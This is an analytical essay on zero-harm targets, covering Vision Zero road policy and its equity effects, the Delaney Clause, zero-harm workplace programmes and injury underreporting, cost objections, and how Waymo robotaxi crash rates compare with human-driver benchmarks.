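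A fair test would record spending, or miles of street rebuilt, before looking at deaths, and then compare cities of similar density, income and car use. Schneider and colleagues recorded only whether a city had adopted the goal. Ferenchak tried to get a more direct measure by counting words in the cities' action plans. Cities that wrote more about cyclists and technology had better results for cyclists, and those that wrote more about enforcement had worse results for pedestrians. But cities may not carry out their plans, and with a dozen terms and only 18 cities, some of the links could be due to chance.

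There is therefore good evidence that slower traffic and redesigned streets save lives, but only weak evidence that a pledge leads a city to make those changes. Sweden did spend far more on safer roads after adopting the goal, but the agency responsible for meeting it also ran the main roads. An American mayor cannot set standards for cars and often needs the state's permission to change a speed limit or install a traffic camera. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that, as first written, would have required new cars to have software preventing them from going more than 10 miles an hour over the speed limit.

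### Who benefits and who is fined in New York

Safety programmes can also distribute their benefits and burdens unevenly. *Equity and Social Justice considerations in road safety work* (Abebe, Belin and Edvardsson Björnberg, 2024) draws on New York's policy documents and interviews with 12 people, including city officials, campaigners and researchers. It reports fairness problems in where the city made improvements, in the social and economic effects of its methods, and in how it consulted residents.

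New York ranks streets and areas by the number of pedestrians killed or seriously injured and gives priority to the worst. But Transportation Alternatives found that wealthy, white neighbourhoods had received plazas and protected bike lanes, while the city relied heavily on policing in poorer neighbourhoods and in those where most residents were Black or Latino. Black and Latino people make up about half of the city's population, but in 2022 they received 92 percent of the summonses for jaywalking and 84 percent of those for cycling on the pavement. Cyclists received these summonses even on streets with no other safe place to ride.

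Black and Latino New Yorkers did not get more safety in return. From 2014 to 2020, traffic deaths rose by 2 percent among Black New Yorkers and 7 percent among Latino New Yorkers, while falling by 20 percent among white New Yorkers. These figures come from an advocacy group and are not adjusted for changes in each group's population. They also include 2020, when the pandemic disrupted travel. The disparities in summonses are harder to explain away, because they are so large that the differences in behaviour would have to be enormous.

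Doing less in poor neighbourhoods would also be unfair, because their residents face greater danger. Across the 100 largest cities, Schneider and colleagues found 18.1 deaths per 100,000 people a year in low-income areas in 2018–2022, compared with 7.1 in high-income areas, and the gap had grown. A raised crossing protects people in poor neighbourhoods without anyone stopping or fining them. A jaywalking ticket puts responsibility back on the pedestrian, the approach Vision Zero was meant to replace. New York legalised jaywalking in 2024, ten years after it adopted the goal.

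## Food additives, workplaces and the arguments against zero targets

In 1958, almost four decades before Sweden adopted Vision Zero, the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. This was zero in the sense of a ban, one of the three meanings of the term. In 1960 Congress adopted the same rule for colourings.

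### The Delaney Clause

The risk from a carcinogen depends on how potent it is and how much of it people consume. For small amounts, regulators usually assume a simple relationship:

lifetime cancer risk = potency × average daily dose

Once tests showed that an additive caused cancer in rats, the Delaney Clause made it illegal in any amount. The rule was reasonable in 1958, when scientists knew of few carcinogens and had no accepted way to estimate a safe dose. Chemists usually measured residues in parts per million, so any they could detect were fairly large.

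Over the next few decades, chemists learned to detect parts per billion and then parts per trillion. The law also treated chemicals that seep into food from its packaging as additives, so a better instrument could make a product illegal even though neither the food nor the packaging had changed. In a 1979 case about plastic drinks bottles, a federal appeals court in Washington let the FDA disregard trivial seepage when deciding whether a chemical counted as an additive.

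The courts refused to make a similar exception for carcinogens that were clearly additives. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the Washington court considered two dyes that the FDA had approved for cosmetics. The agency put the lifetime risk of cancer at no more than 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19. If all 240 million or so Americans had used the orange dye, there would have been about a 1 in 80 chance that it caused even one cancer. The red dye would have caused about 27 cancers over their lifetimes, or one every two or three years. Both risks were far below the 1 in a million a year that Britain's HSE treats as broadly acceptable. The court agreed that they were trivial if the estimates were right, but ruled that Congress had not allowed for an exception.

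Pesticides caused the most trouble. The clause applied to residues in processed food if they were more concentrated than the law allowed on the raw crop, so a residue could be legal on a fresh tomato and illegal in tomato paste. In 1987 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, described a "Delaney paradox", in which the ban could keep a new, weakly carcinogenic pesticide off the market while farmers kept using an older, more dangerous one. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to allow residues with negligible risks, but in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) another appeals court ruled that the agency had no power to do so.

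In 1996 Congress replaced the zero standard for pesticides with the Food Quality Protection Act, which requires a "reasonable certainty" that no harm will result from people's total exposure to a pesticide, including through drinking water. The new standard is looser for tiny cancer risks, but it is stricter in that it covers every kind of harm, applies to raw as well as processed food, and normally adds a tenfold safety margin for children.

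Congress had already made an exception for saccharin. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats. Diabetics and dieters had no other low-calorie sweetener, and many protested. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. It dropped the requirement in 2000, after researchers found that saccharin causes tumours in rats in a way that does not apply to people.

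The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval for Red No. 3, a dye used in products such as candy hearts and strawberry milk (National Agricultural Law Center, *FDA Bans Red Dye No. 3*). Campaigners had petitioned the agency in 2022, citing studies in which the dye caused cancer in male rats. FDA (2025) said it was acting "as a matter of law". The agency had found no risk to human health, and other countries still allow some uses of the dye (Covington, *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization for the Use of FD&C Red No. 3*, 2025). The order takes effect in January 2027 for food and a year later for medicines that people swallow.

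The FDA stopped allowing Red No. 3 in cosmetics in 1990 but left it in food for another 35 years. Officials may be slow to apply an absolute rule when they think the danger is negligible. More recently, the agency cited the Delaney Clause when it withdrew approval for certain uses of three solvents in food colourings, and noted that industry had abandoned them, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives*.

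The case for the clause is still good when the additive is a dye. Red No. 3 only makes food look better, manufacturers have other red colourings, and a simple ban avoids decades of argument about doses. A ban makes much less sense when people would lose something they value, or when the likely replacement is more dangerous.

### Zero harm at work

Companies mostly use zero as a goal for their existing activities. Construction and mining firms have adopted slogans such as "zero harm", "target zero" and "beyond zero", and some Australian employers recruit "zero harm managers". Emmitt Nelson, who chaired an American construction industry task force on zero accidents, argued for zero using the example of an imaginary company with 100 workers and five serious injuries last year. He argued that if the owner set a goal of two injuries for this year, every worker could think it acceptable to be one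 of the two.

The best-known success is the construction of the venues for the 2012 London Olympics, where people worked 80 million hours (40,000 years of work at 2,000 hours a year) without a death. At the average death rate for British construction in 1999/2000, a project of that size would have had about two deaths on average, and none about 15 percent of the time. British construction had become safer by 2012, which makes luck an even more plausible explanation. The project's unusually low accident rate is better evidence that its managers did something right.

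Sherratt and Dainty (2017), in *UK construction safety*, compared large British contractors with and without zero policies from 2011/12 to 2014/15. They sorted 20 of the biggest firms by what the companies' websites said about safety. Neucom's *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020), a critique by a firm that investigates industrial accidents, gives their results:

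| | 9 firms with zero policies | 11 firms without |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Major injuries | 214 | 135 |
| Deaths and major injuries per £1 billion of turnover | 7 | 6 |

Sherratt and Dainty concluded that a worker was marginally more likely to have a serious accident at a firm with a zero policy. They urged caution, and the numbers are too small to support a firmer conclusion. The rates imply that the nine firms did about 58 percent of the work. If both groups had been equally safe, there would have been about an 11 percent chance of all four deaths happening at those nine firms. The difference in the combined rate could also easily be due to chance. Turnover is also a crude measure of exposure, because £1 billion spent on tunnels involves different work from £1 billion spent on offices.

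Neucom mainly objects that a website cannot show what happens on a building site. It believes that three of the four deaths were at one contractor, Laing O'Rourke, whose head of safety openly dismissed zero targets. If that company belongs in the other group, the zero firms had one death and the rest had three. The result therefore depends on how a single company is classified. But Neucom reclassified the company after the deaths were known, which is as unfair a test as judging a city's commitment to Vision Zero by its results.

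The study therefore does not show that zero policies are dangerous, but the evidence that they help is no better. Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017), in *Vision Zero*, defend zero at work as a process, not a target, based on the belief that all accidents are preventable. Sherratt and Dainty, in *Responses to the Vision Zero Articles*, ask why a company with that belief should not aim for zero accidents. They also say the claimed benefits lack empirical support. Companies that adopt a zero policy may already care more about safety, and deaths at work are falling anyway. Fatal accidents at work in the EU fell by about 70 percent between 1994 and 2020, according to OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia run by the EU's workplace safety agency.

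### How bonuses hide injuries

A company's injury record depends on how many people get hurt and how many of them report it:

reported injuries = actual injuries × share reported

Suppose a factory has 20 injuries a year and workers report ten of them. The company then offers a bonus for a low injury count, and workers report only five. Recorded injuries have halved, but just as many people were hurt, and managers have five fewer chances to learn about a hazard and fix it.

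Claims Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Workers from Reporting Injuries?* (2012) describes two schemes that worried the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace regulator. In one, workers who went a year without an injury could win a prize, and in the other, a team received a bonus if none of its members was injured. The team bonus is probably worse, because a worker who reports a broken finger costs colleagues their bonus.

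A 2010 survey found that about 22 percent of American manufacturers rewarded low injury rates, according to ECRI's *GAO Report* (2012). Inaccurate injury records can also mislead regulators, since OSHA uses employers' records to decide where to send inspectors.

Evidence on how much schemes that reward low injury counts reduce reporting is limited. The US Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found little research on the question, although several experts saw a link. The lawyers Downs and Conn complain that the office relied almost entirely on anecdotes from interviews. That is a fair criticism of any estimate of the problem's size, but rewarding a low count still gives workers a reason not to report injuries, and unreported injuries are hard to study.

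Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and a leading critic of zero targets, thinks the damage goes beyond inaccurate records. In *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, Dekker and Pitzer (2015) argue that companies manipulate injury counts when bonuses, contracts and promotions depend on them. In one extreme case they mention, a contractor's dead workers were flown to its home country. They also cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, which found that fewer reported incidents went with a higher death rate (a correlation of −0.82).

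This strong negative correlation does not show that hiding injuries caused deaths. Dekker and Pitzer present it as a finding about individual construction sites, whereas Neucom describes it as a pattern in national figures. Changes in the economy or in the kind of work people did could have affected both national figures. The correlation is still good evidence against treating a low incident count as proof that deaths are unlikely at a workplace.

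A workplace with few minor injuries can still be at risk of a major accident. In 2010 a blowout at the Macondo well killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which had supposedly gone six years without an injury. Tidy decks and gloves can prevent falls and cut hands, but they don't help anyone interpret a pressure test on a well. A long run without minor injuries may even make managers less willing to believe that something serious is wrong.

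### Does an unreachable goal discourage people?

Workers may also stop taking a zero target seriously. Sherratt (2014), in *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry*, writes that such programmes may inspire some people but alienate others who think zero is unattainable in a dangerous industry. Dekker and Pitzer cite a survey of 16,000 workers that found widespread cynicism about zero. The Australian safety consultant Robert Long argues that an impossible goal prepares people for failure.

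Psychologists have generally found that people work harder for more difficult goals if they are committed to them and able to reach them. If a goal is too far away, they may give up. The philosophers Henok Girma Abebe, Sven Ove Hansson and Karin Edvardsson Björnberg, who reviewed the arguments against Vision Zero, reply that a goal can be useful if people can get closer to it, even if they never reach it. People don't abandon the goal of ending human trafficking because some trafficking will probably continue. Sweden missed its first interim target by almost 200 deaths but went on to build safer roads.

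Experts can also be wrong about what is possible. In 1953 the World Health Organization dismissed a proposal to eradicate smallpox as unrealistic. When an international programme began in 1967, the disease was killing about two million people a year. Nobody has caught it since 1978. Smallpox was unusually suitable for eradication because it has no animal host in which the virus could survive once people stopped infecting one another.

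A zero target's effect on motivation probably depends on how much control people have. A road engineer who knows that deaths will continue can still put up the next barrier and expect it to save lives. But a labourer who has promised a year without accidents fails after one cut finger, even if a badly designed tool caused it.

### Freely chosen risks and paternalism

Other critics object that some deaths are an acceptable result of how people choose to live. Beate Elvebakk, a Norwegian researcher, argued in 2005 that society lets people ski, swim and fish even though some of them die doing so. She thinks driving is more like these private activities than like work, where an employer controls the conditions. Richard Allsop of University College London argued, also in 2005, that people use roads to live full lives and that safety is only one of the things they value.

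Abebe, Hansson and Edvardsson Björnberg reply that most people who die on the roads did not want to take a risk; they had to travel, and the available roads were dangerous. Even people who choose dangerous activities usually want something other than the danger. A bungee jumper, for example, wants the thrill and would presumably prefer a safer cord if the jump felt the same.

This reply is convincing for a child using a crossing or a commuter who has no bus to take. It is weaker for a motorcyclist who rides fast on an empty road, because slowing down would make the ride safer but also change the experience. Elvebakk's argument can justify letting people take some risks themselves, but not a road system that imposes those risks on everybody else.

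Allsop (2016) also raises a more practical worry in *Vision Zero is flawed, but we should harness its spirit*, which is that talk of eliminating road deaths could distract people from the immediate task of continuing to reduce them. Interim targets and yearly indicators partly address this worry by giving officials something to do now.

Critics also call zero targets paternalistic, meaning that they restrict people for their own good. Elvebakk argued in 2015 that technology makes this worse, because a drunk person can disobey a law against drink-driving but cannot start a car fitted with an alcohol interlock. Abebe, Hansson and Edvardsson Björnberg answer that drunk drivers and speeders endanger other people, so stopping them is not paternalism.

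They are right about interlocks and speed limiters, but they go too far in saying that the charge of paternalism "does not get off the ground". Helmets and seat belts mainly protect the wearer, and Sweden tracks the use of both as part of its road-safety programme. Defenders of helmet and seat-belt rules have to argue that a little paternalism is justified, which is easier for a seat belt than for a ban on motorcycles. Many of the most effective measures, such as median barriers, avoid the problem because they take away no choice that a sensible driver would want.

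### Would the money save more lives elsewhere?

Cost is a more serious objection. Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road-safety researcher, warned in 1999 that eliminating traffic deaths could be so expensive that more people would die overall. The first safety measures usually prevent many deaths for little money, but each further step towards zero tends to cost more per life saved.

Suppose a government has $400 million to divide between a road programme and a hospital programme. These invented figures are the deaths that each successive $100 million would prevent:

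| Spending on the programme | Deaths prevented on roads | Deaths prevented in hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | 100 | 50 |
| Second $100 million | 40 | 45 |
| Third $100 million | 15 | 35 |
| Fourth $100 million | 5 | 30 |

The government prevents 160 deaths if it spends everything on roads and 235 if it divides the money equally, so pursuing zero road deaths would result in 75 more deaths overall. The last $100 million spent on roads saves five people, at $20 million each, while the first $100 million spent on hospitals would have saved 50, at $2 million each. In this example, Elvik's argument does not justify neglecting roads, because the first $100 million saves the most lives there.

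Elvik's comparison depends on where the money would otherwise go. If a transport ministry cancels a barrier and spends the savings on a faster motorway, no hospital patient benefits. The comparison is strongest when one authority controls both the transport and health budgets. Preventing the last few cases of a harm can also be good value. Once smallpox was gone, countries could stop vaccinating against it, so the final cases were worth a great deal of money to prevent. Eliminating road deaths would not bring a similar saving, because a country would still have to maintain its barriers.

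Elvik also argued that costly safety measures make a society poorer, and that people in poorer societies die younger. Abebe, Hansson and Edvardsson Björnberg reject this calculation because money spent on safety is also income for the people who supply it, and because the link between wealth and long life is complicated and poorly understood. Their criticism is reasonable, but it does not affect the hospital example, where patients die because the government spent the money elsewhere, whatever happens to national income.

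### Setting the goal before the compromise

Abebe, Hansson and Edvardsson Björnberg have a better reply. They argue that a society can compromise either before or after it sets a goal. Governments usually compromise first on unemployment. Officials work out how low it can go without damaging other economic goals, and make that level the target. With murder, the goal comes first and the compromises come later. No police force aims for an economically ideal number of murders, although every force has a limited budget and has to leave some work undone.

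Vision Zero follows the second approach. Its defenders accept that a country cannot stop all traffic immediately, and that roads, schools and hospitals must share a limited budget. But they consider each compromise unsatisfactory and want it replaced as soon as someone finds a safer arrangement.

This answers Elvik's fear that a government with a zero target must keep spending on roads until nobody dies. The government could divide the $400 million equally this year and still regard the remaining deaths as unacceptable. Refusing to accept those deaths can also have practical benefits. Sweden got its 2+1 roads because Tingvall's team kept looking for alternatives when motorways were too expensive.

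However, the reply doesn't explain how to divide the next $100 million. Besides its goal for roads, Sweden has a goal of zero deaths from fire, suicide and accidents at work. Calling every one of these deaths unacceptable doesn't help a minister decide which to prevent first. The minister still has to compare how many lives each programme would save and at what cost, as Elvik recommended. A poor choice would lead to more deaths, even if the government calls its compromise temporary.

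A temporary compromise can also last for decades. Nobody has to say when it will end, and an official who calls every shortfall temporary is hard to hold to account. Setting the goal first works better if someone must regularly publish the current compromise, the number of people it leaves exposed and the safer options that have become affordable.

### Which zeros help and which do harm

A zero target is useful only if the harm it covers is serious enough to justify the effort. Vision Zero meets this test because it is limited to deaths and serious injuries, while the Delaney Clause covered risks too small for anyone to have observed in people. Many workplace programmes count every minor accident, which makes sense where small accidents turn into large ones. Most big house fires start as small fires, for example, so preventing small fires saves lives. But slips and falls at a nuclear plant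 don't lead to meltdowns, so eliminating them doesn't make a meltdown any less likely.

It also matters who is penalised when a zero target is missed. Vision Zero is meant to put pressure on the people who can redesign a road, while a team bonus punishes injured workers and their colleagues. American schools went furthest in penalising individuals. From the late 1980s, many adopted "zero tolerance" rules on weapons and drugs that required harsh punishment for any violation. One school suspended a ten-year-old girl over a small knife that her mother had packed for cutting an apple, although she gave it to her teacher as soon as she found it in her lunchbox. Studies have linked such suspensions to higher risks of dropping out and committing crimes, so the policy may have made the problem worse.

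The girl's punishment also taught her classmates to keep quiet about any knife they found. A zero target needs the opposite incentive, because people can fix only the hazards they know about. OSHA recommends rewarding workers who identify hazards or help investigate accidents and near misses. Reports may then rise as a workplace becomes safer, so managers should not treat the increase as a failure. They also need a measure that is hard to manipulate, such as deaths or the kind of hospital records Sweden uses to count serious traffic injuries.

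## Driverless taxis measured against human drivers

Driverless taxis have better harm data than any other deployed AI system. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, also publishes how many miles its cars travel with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million such miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Researchers can use the crash reports and mileage figures together to compare Waymo's harm rate with a human benchmark.

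### How to build a human benchmark

Driverless taxis are hard to compare with human drivers mainly because companies and people report different things. Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report any physical contact, and the records include a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. A human driver usually has to report a crash only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage, and many drivers don't report even those crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

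Waymo accounts for unreported human crashes by concentrating on the more serious ones and raising the human rate for injury crashes. An estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. With this correction, Waymo's cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, rather than 74 percent fewer. The 32 percent is a national estimate, and drivers in San Francisco may report more or fewer of their crashes than the national average.

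The crash rates for Waymo and human drivers must also use the same unit. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo's figures count each of its own vehicles that crashes, so they should be compared with the second rate. If they were compared with the first, a Waymo fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would appear to crash almost twice as often.

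The comparison also has to cover similar roads. Waymo leaves freeways out of both sides because its cars have driven few miles on them. It also gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It cannot match the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are yearly averages. The comparison also includes little driving in snow, because none of Waymo's cities gets much.

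Crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were also down by 82 percent. This figure is a useful check on the injury result, which may be biased because robotaxis often travel with nobody inside to hurt. Airbags inflate whether or not the seats are occupied, and the figure includes no correction for unreported human crashes.

### Two studies, two benchmarks

Waymo's cars had 182 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, or 0.67 per million miles. At the human rate of 3.77 per million miles, there would have been about 1,023. Waymo's percentages imply 3 crashes in which somebody was seriously injured or killed, against an expected 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably at least 85 percent. These counts include every crash in which another vehicle or person hit the Waymo, regardless of fault.

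Waymo has an interest in these results, although it publishes the underlying data and journals have reviewed its methods. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, built a different benchmark. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed the Waymo crashes that people would not have reported, instead of estimating the crashes that people fail to report. They read the description of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each answer.

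IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that driverless Waymos had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. The analysis started with 1,692 records. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without an actual crash left 736. Of these, 22 percent were serious enough to report to the police, including 64 that involved a driverless Waymo. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

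The reasonable-person test is subjective, but only a large number of misjudgments would overturn the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes. For its total to be that high, the researchers would have to have dismissed 139 crashes that deserved a police report. They also found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The studies agree much less about individual cities:

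| City | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | IIHS: crashes worth reporting to police, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | −87% | not included |
| All | −82% | −68% |

San Francisco has the largest reduction in one column and nearly the smallest in the other. The two studies count different crashes, but the benchmarks probably explain much of the gap. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but its human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Teoh and colleagues used crashes and mileage from the whole urban area around each city, including quieter places than those where Waymo mostly drove. That would make the human rate too low for a fair comparison. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's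 small reduction may also reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. Waymo only began limited driverless operation there in 2024, so IIHS had a small sample, and a difference of a few crashes would have reversed the result. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with about 11 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 68. The early result was therefore probably bad luck, or a problem that Waymo has since fixed. It is still a good reason not to assume that a safety record from Phoenix will hold in another city.

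Neither study covers the rest of the industry. IIHS also found 50 reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed its robotaxi service, and 10 involving cars from Amazon's Zoox. Nobody outside those companies can turn these counts into rates, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every crash description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

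### What the data show about deaths

Waymo's mileage is still too small to show whether its cars prevent deaths. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, uses a round figure of one fatal crash per 100 million miles for human drivers. At that rate, human drivers would have about 2.7 fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The rate counts a crash once even if it involves several vehicles, so it somewhat understates how often a driver is involved in one. If the average fatal crash involved 1.5 vehicles, human drivers would be involved in about four over the same distance.

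At least two fatal crashes have involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died (Humanoid Liability). NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of another empty Waymo. Waymo says its car was yielding to a pedestrian. A second vehicle then struck the rider and fled (Boing Boing, 2025).

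Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles. With so few crashes, the 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.09 to 2.7. Waymo's cars could therefore be involved in fatal crashes anywhere from a tenth as often to nearly three times as often as Koopman's average driver.

Counting only the fatal crashes that a Waymo caused would not make the comparison more conclusive. Neither of the two fatal crashes appears to have been the Waymo's fault, so the count would be zero in 271.3 million miles, and the rule of three would put the upper bound at 1.1 per 100 million miles. But the human benchmark would also have to leave out drivers who were hit while waiting at a red light, which would lower it considerably.

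Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to show that it was as safe as the average driver. He was writing when Waymo provided 50,000 rides a week. At five miles a ride, that comes to 13 million miles a year, and by the rule of three Waymo needed 300 million:

300 million ÷ 13 million ≈ 23 years

Longer rides lowered the estimate to about 20, but Waymo has since grown so much that this figure is out of date. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, and its cars drove about 51 million more in the next three months. At that pace, they would drive 300 million miles in about a year and a half.

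Koopman's calculation assumes no fatal crashes. After two, the required distance rises from 300 million miles to about 630 million. Waymo would need to drive another 359 million miles without a third, which would take until roughly the spring of 2028 at its present rate. A benchmark twice as strict would double the total to about 1.26 billion miles.

Koopman called Waymo's statements that it was already saving lives "hype". The data on deaths alone still do not support the claim, but the data on serious injuries make it much more plausible than when he wrote, because fatal and serious-injury crashes often have the same causes, such as high speed or a driver running a red light. Waymo also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who initiated them, and 82 percent when it replaced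 the other driver. However, Waymo ran the test itself, and the results don't show how the software would handle situations the simulation leaves out.

### The average driver or a careful one

All these comparisons use the average for human drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo defends this choice by arguing that it measures how its cars change the existing level of danger. A robotaxi replaces some mixture of sober and drunk driving, so the average is a reasonable benchmark for a city that wants fewer injuries.

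Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes is measured against average human drivers, so it is less reassuring to a sober passenger who would otherwise have driven carefully. In simulations, Waymo compares its cars with a stricter model, a driver who is unimpaired and watching the developing conflict. Nobody can calculate that driver's crash rate on real roads, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. If such drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo's reduction relative to them would be 64 percent. Waymo's cars would be no better than careful drivers only if careful drivers had at least 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average.

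A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo uses real data and comes closer to a strict benchmark. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Better vehicles therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage. The study did not separate careful drivers from careless ones.

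Britain has chosen the stricter standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for Britain's roads to be safer overall than they would be without such vehicles. The quoted wording resembles the test for careless driving, which is whether someone fell below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply that test to a single manoeuvre, without a crash or statistics, so a car that drives past a stopped school bus fails it even if the car's injury rate is excellent.

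No one has measured the harm rate of careful and competent drivers. Regulators can judge whether a car behaved as such a driver would, but without that rate they cannot easily verify that a fleet is as safe. The average driver's harm rate is easy to measure, but many people consider matching it too low a standard.

### How safe before deployment?

The best-known case for accepting a low standard is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation. It models the introduction of automated cars when they are only 10 percent safer than the average driver, and compares this with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. The early start saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades, because people go on dying in ordinary cars during the wait. Early cars also gain experience on real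 roads, which may help engineers improve them sooner.

The public would have trouble seeing the lives that safer automated cars save. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and automated cars take over a tenth of the driving. If they are 10 percent safer than human drivers, they prevent 400 deaths a year, but about 3,600 people still die in crashes involving them, or about ten a day. Reporters can name a company involved in each of those deaths, but nobody can identify the 400 people who would otherwise have died.

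RAND's conclusion depends on the public tolerating the early deaths, because a strong reaction could wipe out the benefit it calculated. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both programmes. If an early death leads to a long ban, a company that started later with a better car might save more people.

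Surveys suggest that people want much more than a 10 percent improvement. Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people about different levels of traffic risk for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). Respondents would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, and half hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's. Waymo has 5.6 times fewer injury crashes than human drivers and about 19 times fewer serious ones, so it meets the first standard on city streets but not the second.

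Part of the demand for very safe driverless cars may come from overconfidence. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan argued in 2021 that people who consider themselves better than average drivers want a car that drives better than they think they do. Many of them must be wrong about their ability, but a careful driver could be worse off in a car that is only 10 percent safer than the average driver. RAND counted lives across the whole population, whereas a passenger deciding whether to get in cares about their own. Pedestrians do not choose the risk the car poses to them, and people generally tolerate less risk when they did not choose it.

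At a conference in October 2025, an interviewer asked Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, whether society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi. "I think that society will," she replied. The two known fatal crashes involving Waymos are a poor test of her prediction, because other vehicles ran into the Waymos, which were empty. What happened to Cruise and Uber is evidence against it, although neither had a safety record like Waymo's. Acceptance could also mean only that people keep using a service after a death, not that they consider the death tolerable.

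Some supporters of Vision Zero share RAND's worry about delay. Hansson and Belin, writing with the philosopher Björn Lundgren in *Self-Driving Vehicles* (2021), warn that a low tolerance for crashes caused by driverless cars may hold back systems that would substantially reduce the danger. They also expect new risks, such as pedestrians stepping into the road because they trust the car to brake.

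A long-term goal of zero deaths is compatible with deploying a car that still kills people, provided that it kills fewer than human drivers do. Unlike RAND's approach, this goal requires the car to keep improving after it becomes safer than the average driver. Waymo says it is committed to Vision Zero, and points out that its cars keep to the speed limit and that it requires every passenger to wear a seat belt. Waymo also carries more of the responsibility for crashes than a carmaker does, because it designs the driving system and operates the car, so it cannot blame a careless motorist at the wheel.

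### What an average hides

On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into a part of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, that was closed for construction. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions and suspended driverless freeway rides in its other cities.

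Waymo's 82 percent figure excludes freeways, so the ban does not contradict it. Even on city streets, a crash rate leaves out failures that do not cause a collision. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* notes that such delays rarely appear in the reports that companies must send to the government. If a patient died because of such a delay, the crash rate would probably not include the death.

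These are also mistakes people rarely make. Most drivers understand a row of cones, or a police car weaving across the lanes to slow everyone down. A driverless car can be much better than a person at noticing a cyclist but much worse at understanding these situations, and averaging the two hides the weakness.

The danger may also fall on different people. Waymo's figures show reductions in injury crashes of 93 percent for pedestrians, 86 percent for cyclists and 82 percent for motorcyclists, but these groups do not include road workers in closed freeway lanes. Suppose robotaxis prevented 100 injuries among drivers and caused ten among road crews. The total would fall by 90, but the crews would have good reason to object. No worker has been hurt so far, and waiting for an injury rate would have meant waiting until some were.

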